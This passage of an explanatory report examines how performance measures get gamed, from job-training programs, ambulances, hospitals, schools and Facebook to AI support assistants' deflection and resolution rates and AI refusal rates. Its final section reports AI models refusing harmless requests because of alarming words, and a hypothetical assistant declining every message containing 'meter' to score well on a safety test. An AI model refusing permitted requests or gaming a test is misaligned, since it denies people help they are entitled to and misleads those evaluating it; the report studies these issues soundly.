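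*U.S. Employment and Training Programs and Performance Standards System Design* (Courty, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) lists the law's measures. The main employment rate left out people who already had jobs, and the law extended the follow-up to six months. Other measures compared each trainee's earnings before and after the program, and surveys covered trainee and employer satisfaction. States had to take their figures from unemployment insurance records, which center staff do not write.

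Economists already knew of a flaw in comparing earnings before and after training. People often join a program just after their earnings have fallen, for instance because they lost a job, and many would have recovered without help. The comparison credits the center with that recovery.

The law also changed how the government set targets. Under the old program, most states used a federal formula that lowered a center's target if local unemployment was high or if the center enrolled more people on welfare. Under the new one, states negotiated their targets with the department, using past results as a guide. Negotiation allows for local knowledge, but it also risks a ratchet effect, in which good results lead to higher targets later.

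The early revisions may not have brought any of the measures much closer to the program's goal. In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) compared the short-term measures with estimates of the training's long-term effects on participants. The relationship was weak and sometimes negative. One possible reason is that good training can lead people to study further, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later. They also found that cream-skimming had only a small effect on the program's efficiency, so the most discussed problem may have mattered less than the choice of measure.

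Courty and Marschke are more hopeful. They think the department learned from each round and that its measures improved, though slowly. They argue that nobody can tell in advance how easily staff will game a measure, so the only way to find a good one is to try it and watch what people do. Rewarding employment rates, for example, could break their link with earnings gains, as in Goodhart's law. Courty and Marschke later turned this idea into a statistical test for gaming. They also suggest hiding the measurement date from centers by checking on each trainee on a random day within a long window.

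### English ambulances after 2017

By 2015 the eight-minute ambulance target covered about half of all emergency calls in England. In 2015–16 services missed it even for the most serious calls, reaching 72.5% in time instead of the required 75%, according to the National Audit Office's *NHS Ambulance Services* (2017). Services could also game the target without rewriting any records, because a paramedic in a car could stop the clock even if the patient needed an ambulance to get to the hospital and then waited a long time for one.

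NHS England's board paper *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017) lists this among the habits that the target encouraged. Control rooms also sent several vehicles to one call and kept redirecting them. Nationally, one vehicle in four turned back before it reached a patient, according to NHS England's *New ambulance service standards announced* (2017). Less urgent calls had no national target, and those patients could wait for hours.

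The new standards changed several things at once:

- Services now had to reach the most urgent patients in seven minutes on average, so every late arrival counted, including those that had already missed the old limit.
- NHS England added a limit that 90% of calls in each category had to meet, which left one patient in ten outside the standard instead of one in four.
- If a patient needed to go to the hospital, only a vehicle that could take them there stopped the clock.
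- Every category of call that got a vehicle now had a time standard.

*Ambulance Response Programme* (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017), a University of Sheffield study, evaluated the changes before they went national. It had good evidence on one part, which gave call handlers more time to find out what was wrong before sending a vehicle. The researchers compared services that tried this with services that had not yet done so, and adjusted for the season, the number of calls and delays at hospitals. Of 30 indicators, 23 improved and two got worse, both for less urgent calls. The researchers estimated that the change would free about 10,000 vehicles a week across England to answer other calls.

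The share of calls in the second most urgent group that got a response within eight minutes also rose, by 6.6%. Some of that gain may come simply from starting the clock later, because the change allowed a delay of at least two more minutes on calls that took a long time to assess. The fall in the number of vehicles per call is more convincing, since a later clock start does not by itself reduce that number.

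However, that change was to how staff handled calls, not to the target. Turner and colleagues could not run the same comparison for the new call categories, which three services tried, because the old and new categories contained different patients. They write that they "cannot say if the new model is 'better' or 'worse'" than the old one. They also could not assess in detail whether patients' health improved. They did find that performance held steady in the three services during a busy period, while it worsened elsewhere.

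*Major policy change to improve ambulance response and efficiency in the NHS*, which the University of Sheffield later wrote to demonstrate the impact of its own research, reports that 93% of patients who need to go to the hospital now get the right vehicle first time, up from about 80%. This figure bears directly on the old trick of sending a car just to stop the clock. It also reports that all regional services now meet the standard for the most serious calls, up from one in ten, but this comparison is much weaker because both the standard and the group of calls had changed.

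It's uncertain whether new gaming appeared. Trusts had once been able to improve their figures by relabelling calls, and the boundaries between categories still matter. In the three trial services, the share of calls in the top category ranged from 6% to 11%. Turner and colleagues attributed this mostly to differences between two systems for assessing calls, but they did not audit whether staff recorded times and categories honestly. NHS England kept adjusting the rules on who can stop the clock, and its *AmbSYS specification* (2019) lets first responders do so in more circumstances for less urgent calls.

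The new standards could not increase the number of ambulances. In 2016, crews lost more than 600,000 hours waiting to hand over patients at hospitals, and Turner and colleagues warned that changes to call handling could have only a limited effect while demand grew faster than funding. Ambulance waits in the winter before January 2023 were among the worst on record, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times*.

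### Fourteen hospitals without the four-hour target

England's emergency departments had missed the four-hour target nationally since July 2015, according to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* In May 2019, 14 hospital trusts stopped reporting against it and began testing the average time patients spend in the department as a measure.

Under the old target, a hospital gained nothing by treating a patient sooner once they had waited more than four hours. With an average, every minute counts, but the average can fall even as the longest waits grow. Suppose 80 patients with minor problems each spend two hours in the department and 20 sicker patients each spend eight. The average is 3 hours 12 minutes. If the hospital speeds up the minor cases by 20 minutes each and lets the sicker patients wait nine hours, the average falls to 3 hours 8 minutes. The test sites therefore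 also monitored long waits and the time until a first assessment.

NHS England's *Clinically led review of NHS access standards*, a September 2019 board paper, says that staff had reported no safety concerns after six weeks but that it was too soon to conclude anything else. By that autumn, the number of patients who spent more than 12 hours in the department had fallen faster at the test sites than in a comparison group, according to NHS England's summary of the review. NHS Providers, which represents trusts, also describes reports of fewer emergency admissions in its *Feedback on the proposed standards*. Fewer admissions would fit Gruber and colleagues' finding that doctors had been admitting patients partly to stop the four-hour clock.

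Outsiders could not check these results. The Independent reported that the college representing emergency doctors had called for public scrutiny of the pilot data. The chief analyst of the King's Fund, a health think tank, wanted NHS England to publish the data before introducing new measures. HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, wrote that NHS England gave the impression of trying to avoid scrutiny. NHS Providers pointed out that nobody had said what a good average wait would be.

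In its 2021 *Clinically led review of urgent and emergency care standards*, NHS England proposed a wider set of measures, including how quickly ambulances hand over their patients. But the test ended in May 2023, and the 14 trusts went back to reporting the four-hour figure.

The trusts had not monitored that figure during the four-year test, because the agreement they signed said that doing so might "contaminate the study design". This was reasonable, because managers who still saw the old number might have kept basing decisions on it. But it also made it impossible to see how the old measure changed as the new one replaced it.

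The 14 trusts fell much further behind the rest of the country after the test began, based on figures in NHS England's *Impact of CRS Field Testing on A&E Timeseries* (2023). In April 2019, the last month before the test, they got 83.6% of patients through within four hours, compared with 85.3% elsewhere. In June 2023, their figures work out at about 68%. Including them again lowered the national rate by 0.7 percentage points, which NHS England fairly calls minimal. But the trusts handle only roughly a tenth of the country's visits, so they were probably six or seven points behind everyone else by then, up from less than two.

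Without the deadline, staff may have let more patients stay longer than four hours, which would be worrying because there is evidence that the deadline saved lives. The gap could also have grown because of the pandemic or local problems at some of the 14 trusts. There are no figures for the years in between, so nobody can tell when the gap first appeared.

### English schools and Progress 8

Until 2016, the main published measure of an English secondary school was the share of its pupils who got at least a C in five GCSE subjects, including English and mathematics. GCSEs are the exams most pupils take at 16. A school could improve its result by raising a pupil's grade from a D to a C but not from a B to an A, so schools had a reason to concentrate on pupils near the C/D border.

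Progress 8 replaced this threshold with an average. It compares each pupil's grades in eight subjects with those of pupils across the country who had similar test results at age 11. Raising any pupil's result by one grade now counts the same, so schools no longer get a special reward for moving someone from a D to a C.

Schools found other ways to raise the score. Many entered pupils for the European Computer Driving Licence, a computer-skills certificate that counted as one of the eight subjects and that some schools taught in a few days. The government later stopped counting it.

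Keeping some pupils also hurt a school's score more under the average than it had under the threshold. The threshold counted a pupil who was certain to fail as one failure, however badly they did. Under Progress 8, a pupil who misses every exam and ends up five grades below expectation lowers the score of a 100-pupil year group by 0.05, as much as five pupils who each fall one grade short. In 2018 the government limited how far one very low result could pull down a school's average.

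Inspectors also worried about "off-rolling", in which a school removes a pupil for its own benefit. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, reported in 2018 that more than 19,000 pupils had left their state school between January 2016 and January 2017, around the start of their exam year, and that about half did not reappear at another state school. Some had moved abroad or to private schools, and off-rolling was not new, so the figure does not show that Progress 8 caused more of it.

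A school can also score well because of whom it admits. When Leckie and Goldstein (2019) adjusted for factors such as poverty in *The importance of adjusting for pupil background in school value-added models*, many schools' positions changed substantially. Progress 8 compares pupils with each other, so its national average stays near zero and can't show whether schools as a whole improved after the switch.

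### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook used to give a lot of weight to the time people spent on its site. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the teams behind its News Feed would instead aim for "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Later that month he said showing fewer viral videos had already cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%.

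To pursue the new goal, Facebook needed a number that its software could maximize. The *Wall Street Journal* described the formula in September 2021, using internal documents. A like earned one point, a share without added text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. Friendly and angry conversations earned the same points. Facebook's own researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage, and a political party in Poland told the company that the new ranking had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative ones. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president, told the newspaper that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that the company had a team to deal with them.

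Facebook revised the weights several times. In September 2020 it cut the value of the "angry" reaction to zero. The *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that people then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, but their activity on the site did not fall.

The internal documents are good evidence that some publishers and parties changed what they posted, but much weaker evidence that the 2018 change made users angrier or more divided. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*, Guess and colleagues (2023) removed shared posts from some users' feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but their political opinions did not measurably change. The experiment tested only one part of the formula over a short period, so it can't show what the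 whole change did over several years.

### Did gaming shrink, move or change form?

All five organizations reduced the problem they were trying to fix, at least on paper. What happened next varied, and so did the strength of the evidence for it.

| Replacement | What it made harder or less rewarding | What people did afterwards | Evidence about the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job training: file-closing day to three-month follow-up | Choosing the best day to report | Supported trainees until the third month, then stopped | Records before the change; a small survey after it |
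| Ambulances: eight minutes to averages and limits for all calls | Stopping the clock with a car | No known new gaming, but no audit either | Comparison group for call handling only |
| Emergency departments: four hours to average wait | Rushing or admitting patients just before four hours | Probably let more patients stay past four hours | Comparison group, with few published results; no four-hour data during the test |
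| Schools: C-grade threshold to Progress 8 | Concentrating on pupils near the border | Entered pupils for easy certificates; possibly removed weak pupils | Before and after, with no comparison group |
| Facebook: time spent to interactions | Holding attention with passive video | Posted content that provoked comments and shares | Internal documents; a later experiment on shared posts |

The 90-day rule is the clearest case of gaming that shrank, because it limited something that had gone on for years. The 20% figure describes how much timing remained under the rule, but nobody calculated the same figure for the earlier program or for the follow-up measures, so the reduction is a reasonable inference rather than a measurement. The ambulance change probably reduced clock-stopping too, and the rise from 80% to 93% is the only before-and-after figure in the five cases that comes close to measuring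 the gaming directly.

In the schools and at Facebook, gaming mostly changed form. Schools had been choosing which pupils to coach, and they began choosing which qualifications to enter them for. Publishers who had competed for viewing time began competing for comments. It's hard to say whether the new behavior was worse, because its harms can't be measured in the same units as missing a C grade. A certificate in computer skills wastes a few days of a pupil's time, while a pupil who loses a school place may lose much more.

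Each new measure came closer than the old one to what the organization wanted, but the people it judged still controlled something, such as the list of subjects, the date when support ended or the tone of a post. The 1998 training law took the most control away from staff by using wage records that they did not write. But Courty and Marschke wrote in 2003 that nobody had yet studied whether its measures reduced cream-skimming.

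The emergency departments' experience is the most practical warning for a company that wants to replace its assistant's deflection rate. The company could stop rewarding the old number but still have someone outside the product team record it, to see whether the old problem had gone away or was only hidden.

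## How can a deflection rate rise while people get less help?

A deflection rate rises when fewer people reach staff, either because the assistant answered more of their questions or because more of them gave up. The clearest example is a US government phone line whose official waiting time was about a sixth of the real one, even though an auditor found the official figure accurate.

### Deflection, containment and resolution

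Containment is narrower than deflection. It counts only conversations that stayed with the assistant from start to finish, in which the customer never joined a queue for a person. In the hypothetical gas supplier's month, 8,500 conversations were deflected, 8,000 contained and 6,600 resolved, but only 3,000 customers said the assistant had helped.

The three measures differ mainly in how they treat people who leave.

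| What the customer does | Deflected? | Contained? | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the answer helped | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves silently after an answer | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Says the answer was wrong, then leaves | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leaves before getting an answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asks for a person and gives up in the queue | Yes | No | No |

Intercom's definitions for its assistant, in Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes*, match most of this table. Its deflection rate includes customers who left before getting an answer and customers who left after reacting negatively to one. In *Fin AI Agent reporting*, Sher lists deflection, resolution and a customer experience score as the three key measures at the top of the standard report. A manager can learn from the gap between the deflection and resolution rates, which in the supplier's case is 1,900 conversations. In every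 one of those, the customer left without an answer or without the person they had asked for.

Silence after an answer is harder to interpret. A customer who wanted to know when a bill was due has no reason to say thank you, so a company may assume that silence means the answer helped. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025), a study of the free text-message counseling service Crisis Text Line, makes the opposite assumption and counts a conversation as unsuccessful if the texter abandons it partway through. Both assumptions are reasonable for most of the people they cover, but a company makes a mistake when it counts silence as success for customers who are in the same position as those texters.

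### The Social Security phone line

The US Social Security Administration pays benefits to about 74 million people. Its national phone line received 93.5 million calls in fiscal year 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025. One of the agency's goals was to reduce the "average speed of answer", the average time callers spend on hold before they speak to an employee. Its *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* reports an average of 15 minutes, down from 27.6 the year before.

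The SSA Office of the Inspector General's audit *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) explains how the agency calculated its average wait. If a caller faces a wait of more than five minutes, the system offers to call them back when their turn comes. The agency counts a caller who accepts the first offer as having waited zero minutes.

Employees spoke to 9.3 million callers who had stayed on hold and 23.8 million whom the agency called back. Those who held waited 59 minutes on average, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. Those who took a callback waited 108.6 minutes. The two ways of averaging these waits give very different answers:

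- With callbacks as zero: (9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) ÷ 33.1 = about 17 minutes.
- With callbacks at their real length: (9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 108.6) ÷ 33.1 = about 95 minutes.

The first result is a little above the official 15 minutes, probably because the sources averaged the months differently. The second is more than six times the official figure.

Waiting an hour and a half at home for a callback is much better than spending an hour and a half on hold. But the agency did not tell people how long the callback would take, and it canceled any request that employees had not reached by the end of the day.

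Because callbacks count as zero, the average can also fall without anyone reaching an employee sooner. About 72% of the callers who spoke to an employee had taken a callback. If 90% had done so and the hold time had stayed at 59 minutes, the official average would have dropped to about six minutes.

This does not seem to have happened in 2025. The average time on hold fell from 51 minutes in October 2024 to 19 minutes in September 2025, and the average callback wait fell from 109 minutes to 62. The official average was about a quarter of the hold time at the start of the year and over a third at the end, which suggests that a smaller share of callers were taking callbacks.

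### Calls that ended without service

About 25 million calls ended without the caller getting any service. Some callers hung up, some missed three callbacks, some had callbacks that the agency canceled at the end of the day, and some got a message to try later because the queues were full. The official average wait excluded all of these calls, although in a typical month those who abandoned the queue had waited between 22 and 38 minutes.

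One person may have made several of these calls. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems*, a 2024 paper on emergency phone lines, uses an estimate that 85% of callers redial immediately after their call drops. Nobody has a comparable figure for Social Security, so the number of people who never got through is unknown.

People who hang up also shorten the wait for everyone behind them. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024) cites a calculation for a heavily loaded call center in which 3.1% of callers give up. Their leaving cuts the average speed of answer from 8.8 seconds to 3.7, because people leave when the queue is longest. A manager who looked only at the average would see faster service.

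### Callers served by automation

The phone system's automated options, including a chatbot that answers 74 common questions, handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025. The agency counts these callers as "served", and its total number of callers served rose by 65% to 68 million.

Automation accounts for all of that growth. A 65% rise implies that the agency served about 41 million callers in 2024, and automation handled only about 3.6 million of them. Employees must therefore have handled about 37 million that year, compared with 33 million in 2025. The estimate is rough because the auditors did not check the 2024 data. For part of 2025 the agency also counted each automated response as a separate call, which may have inflated the automated total.

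It's hard to tell how many of these callers got what they needed. The agency surveys people after their calls, and 87% of those who answered the question said their issue had been resolved on the first contact. But the survey did not go to callers who dealt only with the automated system, which was the fastest-growing part of the service. They could leave feedback on the agency's website, but it collects comments on every kind of service together.

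KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes how John McGing, a former Social Security employee, phoned on behalf of his son to ask how to avoid overpayments that the government might later reclaim. The bot kept giving him stock answers to other questions and didn't respond to his key presses, and he reached a person only after it seemed to malfunction. If he had hung up before then, the agency might have counted him as served, because it counted a call as abandoned in the automated system only if the caller had neither given a response nor completed a task. One story can't show how often this happens, but a survey of people who used the automated system could.

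### Accurate figures and better service

The inspector general concluded that the published figures were accurate and that phone service had improved. The auditors recalculated the monthly figures from the phone system's data and got the same results, and the agency had followed its own definition of a wait. Measures that the agency had less reason to make look good also improved. Callers abandoned 911,000 calls in the queue in September 2025, down from 3.4 million in January.

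Some of the improvement came from moving staff. In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the phones, and the official average fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. Employees assigned to the phones did not serve visitors at their own offices that day. This shift could produce output distortion, where the agency meets its phone target while visitors wait longer at field offices, but the auditors did not examine those offices. Managers reported no major issues to the auditors. The Social Security Administration's response to the audit, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*, says that visitors' average wait fell by nearly 30% over the year.

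The dispute over which wait times to publish began before the audit. On May 22, 2025, the agency's website showed a live hold time of 1 hour 46 minutes and a callback time of 1 hour 44 minutes. In June the agency removed both figures but kept the average speed of answer, which was then 19.2 minutes. USA Today's *How long will you wait for Social Security help* (2025) reports that the commissioner, Frank Bisignano, explained the change to Congress by saying that if the site shows a wait of an hour and a half, "people are going to be discouraged and not call".

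He may be right that live figures would put some people off, and someone who has lost a payment shouldn't be put off. But live figures also let callers pick a quieter hour, and a caller who expects 19 minutes and is still holding after 60 may well give up anyway. Removing the figures made it harder for outsiders to check the agency's claims, so Warren's staff made 50 test calls that month. More than half never reached a person, and the rest waited 102 minutes on average. That was a tiny sample gathered by a political opponent. The auditors later put June's average hold at 64.5 minutes, which is lower than her staff's figure but far higher than the official average of 13.3.

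The agency has since reported much lower figures. Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives an average of 5.6 minutes for the year, and an agency statement in the Cibola Citizen gives 0.6 minutes for July 2026. Callbacks alone are unlikely to explain the July figure, because even if callers took them as often as in 2025, those who stayed on hold would have waited only about two minutes. Critics quoted by the Associated Press, in ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026), attribute the gains partly to temporary staffing shifts and say that bottlenecks have moved elsewhere. Automation now handles 40% of calls, so the biggest uncertainty is probably whether those callers got the help they wanted.

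### When silence costs 99 cents

Intercom's $0.99 charge covers "assumed resolutions", which Fin counts when a customer says nothing for 24 hours after an answer. At this price, the gas supplier's 6,600 resolved conversations would cost $6,534, including $3,564 for customers who never said whether the answer had helped. The share of assumed resolutions may be higher in practice. One Intercom customer, in Scott's *Building a 1st Time Right Metric* (2026), reported that 80% of resolutions were assumed and 20% confirmed.

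Paying by result has an advantage for the buyer, because a vendor that charged for every conversation would earn as much from useless answers as from good ones. Intercom also excludes some of the most doubtful cases. It doesn't charge if the customer leaves before Fin has given an answer, or if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies.

According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom still marks a conversation as resolved and charges for it if the customer gets an answer, asks for a person, and then goes quiet when asked to fill in a form first. A company that added two fields to that form could therefore see its resolution rate rise because more customers gave up before reaching staff.

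The rules are also easy to misunderstand. At one of its events, Intercom told client businesses that they would not pay if an employee replied after Fin's answer. It later corrected this in bosbeest's discussion thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, explaining that an employee's reply makes no difference unless the customer has asked for more help.

### A new denominator

In July 2026 Intercom changed how it calculates the resolution rate for existing customers. Previously, it divided resolved conversations by all conversations in which Fin was active. It now excludes from that total any conversation in which Fin "didn't have the opportunity to answer", for instance because the company using Fin had set it to send that topic to staff.

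Sher gives an example in *Update to Fin performance metrics*. A company has 1,000 conversations. Fin is active in 750 of them, has a chance to answer in 500 and resolves 250. The old resolution rate counted resolutions as a share of the conversations where Fin was active, which gives 250 out of 750, or 33%. The new rate counts only the conversations where Fin had a chance to answer, which gives 250 out of 500, or 50%. The rate rises although no customer gets more help and the bill stays the same.

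There is a good argument for the change, since it makes little sense to mark an assistant down for obeying an instruction to transfer a call about a bereavement. Intercom also announced the change and let customers compare the old and new figures for about a month. But conversations in which a customer asks for a person before asking anything else are also excluded, so they no longer count against the assistant, even though these customers are often the ones who trust it least.

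A support team with a bonus for reaching a 45% resolution rate would have gone from missing the target to beating it overnight. In Sher's example, the "automation rate", which divides resolved conversations by all conversations, stayed at 25%. This rate is harder to raise by excluding difficult cases, but it still counts people who left without saying anything as successes.

### Who comes back

People whose problem remains unsolved often try again, so a recontact rate is the obvious check on assumed resolutions. In May 2026 a customer asked Intercom to provide one in a request titled *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (Osmundsen, 2026). He wrote that the industry commonly treats a customer's silence as evidence of success, but that it is "not a very safe indicator". He wanted companies to look at the resolution and recontact rates together, which would make them a paired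 measure. Intercom marked the request as released the following month.

Intercom's version counts conversations that a customer starts within 24, 48 or 72 hours of an earlier resolution. It divides them by all conversations in the period, including those that didn't involve Fin, which gives a lower rate than dividing by resolved conversations. If 500 of the supplier's 6,600 customers with "resolved" problems returned within 24 hours, that would be about 8% of them, but Intercom's 24-hour rate would be 500 out of 10,000, or 5%.

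The measure wrongly counts customers who come back the next day with an unrelated question, and it misses those who switch to a channel that Intercom can't track, such as a separate phone system. In evidueMaker's *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (August 2026), a user considering building a product to detect such switches asked other customers how often they happened, but nobody gave a rate.

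One user in that discussion had audited some of a company's roughly 2,000 monthly conversations and typically found "only a handful" in which Fin claimed a resolution but the customer was still struggling. The user thought that in most of those, Fin had given a good answer and the customer hadn't followed it. Another user had occasionally seen Fin "resolve" conversations with customers who were clearly still struggling, and blamed how the company had set it up. These reports are evidence that false resolutions happen, but not of how common they are, because several people in the thread were promoting their own tools and satisfied customers have little reason to join such a discussion.

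Another poster raised the case of an assistant that can issue refunds. If it tells a customer that the money is on its way and the payment then fails, the customer may leave happy and not notice for weeks. Even a confirmed resolution would be wrong, and a 72-hour recontact rate would miss the failed payment. The poster suggested checking the company's payment records.

Some people don't come back after a bad experience. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers and found that only 27% would be willing to try a chatbot again after one. A falling recontact rate could mean that the assistant is solving more problems or that its worst-served users have stopped trying. A company can tell which is happening by contacting a random sample of people who didn't get back in touch and asking whether they still have the problem.

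### Klarna's partial retreat

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported one of the best-known early successes for an AI assistant. *Klarna*, a customer story from OpenAI, which supplied the model, lists results from the first month in early 2024. The assistant handled two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, did the work of 700 full-time agents, and had satisfaction scores on par with those of human agents. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

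In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company was recruiting people again. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, he said cost "seems to have been a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality". Fortune (2025) reported that he wanted customers to always have a human to talk to.

Klarna kept using its AI assistant while it recruited people. Siemiatkowski hoped the recruits would eventually replace a few thousand agents whom Klarna was already paying through other companies, so many of them would not take work back from the assistant. Later in 2025 he told investors that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, Customer Experience Dive reported.

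Besides deflection, Klarna's early results covered satisfaction and repeat inquiries, probably the first two checks a careful company would choose, and both looked fine. Siemiatkowski did not say which measure had shown the lower quality, so it's unclear whether those two got worse after the first month or failed to reflect the problem. The 25% fall in repeat inquiries is also hard to interpret without knowing the original rate or how soon a customer had to return to be counted.

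In August 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a smaller reversal, withdrawing 45 job cuts it had announced after introducing a voice bot. The bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, while staff reported rising workloads, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. Both could be true if the total number of calls was growing. The bank's statement, in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, admitted that its original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

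### People who can't afford to be deflected

A false resolution is an annoyance for most customers, but for some of the gas supplier's customers it could lead to an explosion. Suppose a customer types that they can smell gas, gets an answer about meter readings and closes the chat to phone an emergency line. The supplier's dashboard would show the conversation as deflected and contained, and after 24 hours as an assumed resolution. The customer would not return to the chat, so the recontact rate would look good too. The twenty urgent customers who never reached staff account for 0.2% of the month's conversations, too few to change the average satisfaction score much.

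In Missouri, deflected calls did enough harm for a court to measure. People who apply for food aid under the federal SNAP program must complete an interview, which many could do only by phone. According to the plaintiffs' complaint, published by NCLEJ (2022), the state's call center "deflected" calls when it was full, meaning that the system hung up on callers. No AI assistant was involved, and the state was not treating these calls as successes, but the callers were in the same position as a customer whose assistant won't transfer them.

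A May 2024 judgment, available from Justia, found that the state deflected 64,053 calls from the interview line in July 2023. In the first half of that year, the line was open until 6 p.m., but the state routinely began deflecting calls by 2 p.m. The state denied almost 60,000 applications in 2023 because the applicant had not completed an interview.

Little had changed by March 2025. The same line deflected 50,488 calls that month, and the state rejected 48% of applications solely because of a missing interview. Some of those applicants might not have qualified anyway. But the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri's *Order* (2025) concluded that people who clearly qualified "have gone hungry" because of the state's failures.

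The order requires that 90% of callers wait no more than 20 minutes and that the state reject no more than 20% of applications for a missing interview. A deflected caller never joins the queue, so the state could meet the waiting-time target by hanging up on more people. The judge made this harder by requiring the state to keep reporting its deflected calls every month. The state also can't reject someone for missing an interview if they called the line more than once and were deflected.

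## What does a refusal rate measure, and what have AI companies put in its place?

A refusal rate can't show whether an assistant is safe, because it counts correct refusals of harmful requests together with mistaken refusals of harmless ones. In its main safety tests, OpenAI now scores whether each answer is safe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports separate rates for harmful and harmless requests. These numbers are more informative, but they depend heavily on which requests a company tests and which of its filters are switched on.

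### Two errors in one number

The gas supplier's assistant declined 750 of the month's 25,000 requests, a refusal rate of 3%. The reviewers' judgments divide those requests into four groups.

| | Assistant answered | Assistant declined |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request (500)** | 50 harmful answers | 450 correct refusals |
| **Harmless request (24,500)** | 24,200 correct answers | 300 over-refusals |

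The assistant mistakenly answered 50 harmful requests and refused 300 harmless ones, and neither number can be calculated from the 3% refusal rate. The rate would be the same if the assistant had answered every harmful request and refused 750 harmless ones.

The rate also depends on what people ask:

refusal rate = (share of requests that are harmful × share of those declined) + (share that are harmless × share of those declined)

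The supplier's overall refusal rate is 2% × 90% + 98% × 1.2%, or 3%. Suppose a popular video about bypassing gas meters disappears, and only 250 of the next month's 25,000 requests are harmful. The assistant still declines 90% of harmful requests, which is 225, and 1.2% of harmless ones, which is about 303. Its refusal rate falls to 2.1%, although it treats each kind of request as it did before. A manager with a target for reducing over-refusal could report this fall as an improvement.

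Testing the assistant only on harmful requests solves that problem but makes the test very easy to game. An assistant that declines everything scores 100% on the 500 harmful requests, while the supplier's real assistant scores 90%. A less extreme assistant might decline every message that contains the word "meter". If all 500 harmful requests and 4,000 of the harmless ones contain that word, this assistant also scores 100%, even though its over-refusal rate is 16%.

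Sometimes a company wants its chatbot to refuse. Goh and colleagues describe a refund chatbot whose owner wants it to avoid the subject of self-harm because of liability, even if its answer would be safe and kind. They suggest counting refusals as a cautious proxy for safety in such cases, but warn that safety scores do not measure usefulness. Such a refusal protects the company, but it protects the user only if it also tells them where to get help.

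### Early tests of over-refusal

Researchers began to build tests for the second error in 2023. *XSTest* (2023) used safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones, and found that several leading models of the time refused many of them. *XSTest* attributes these refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning the models reacted to alarming words instead of what the person was asking. One version of Meta's Llama 2 replied that questions such as how to blow up a balloon were "not meaningful", while another version answered them. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, altered this behavior but did not reliably make a model safe without also making it overcautious.

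*OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000 harmless prompts that a model might wrongly refuse, a harder subset of 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. Across 32 models from eight families, those that rejected more toxic prompts generally rejected more harmless ones too. A ranking based only on toxic prompts would therefore have put some of the most overcautious models near the top.

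That correlation doesn't prove that every gain in safety must reduce helpfulness. It comes from comparing models from different developers, and crude training could have produced both results.

Over-refusal rates also depend on how hard the harmless prompts are. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to select harmless prompts near the boundary between what a model answers and what it refuses. Average refusal rates were much higher on these prompts than on the OR-Bench pool. Llama 2 models had fairly low refusal rates on OR-Bench, but their rates rose sharply on the selected prompts, while DeepSeek-R1's were more stable. A company could therefore get a low over-refusal rate by testing its assistant on obviously innocent requests.

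### The trade-off in 2026

A similar pattern appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests, usually released with the model. According to *Section 8*, part of an online summary of the card, Mythos Preview responded harmfully to 2.16% of harmful requests, about three times the 0.73% rate of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But it declined only 0.06% of harmless requests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6.

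Almost all of the safety gap between the two models came from one category, illegal and controlled substances. Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of those tests, and Opus 4.6 failed fewer than 5%. The two models scored nearly the same on everything else, so Mythos Preview had become much less overcautious with little loss of safety outside that category.

Anthropic had just added the drugs category. Without it, the two models' overall safety scores would have been almost identical, and readers couldn't have seen the problem from the scores. Even with it, a gap of at least 20 points on drugs shrank to 1.4 points in the overall score because the category was a small part of the test.

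Some improvements may not show up in either rate. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 performed about as well overall as Sonnet 4.6 on its tests of harmful requests, but tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in the conversation. Purpose is often hard to judge because a programmer who wants to fix a security flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may ask the same question.

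### From judging the request to judging the answer

OpenAI changed its approach to such questions with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a request for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused when the same request began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". OpenAI had trained o3 to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply or refuse, so a change of wording could change the outcome even though the information was the same.

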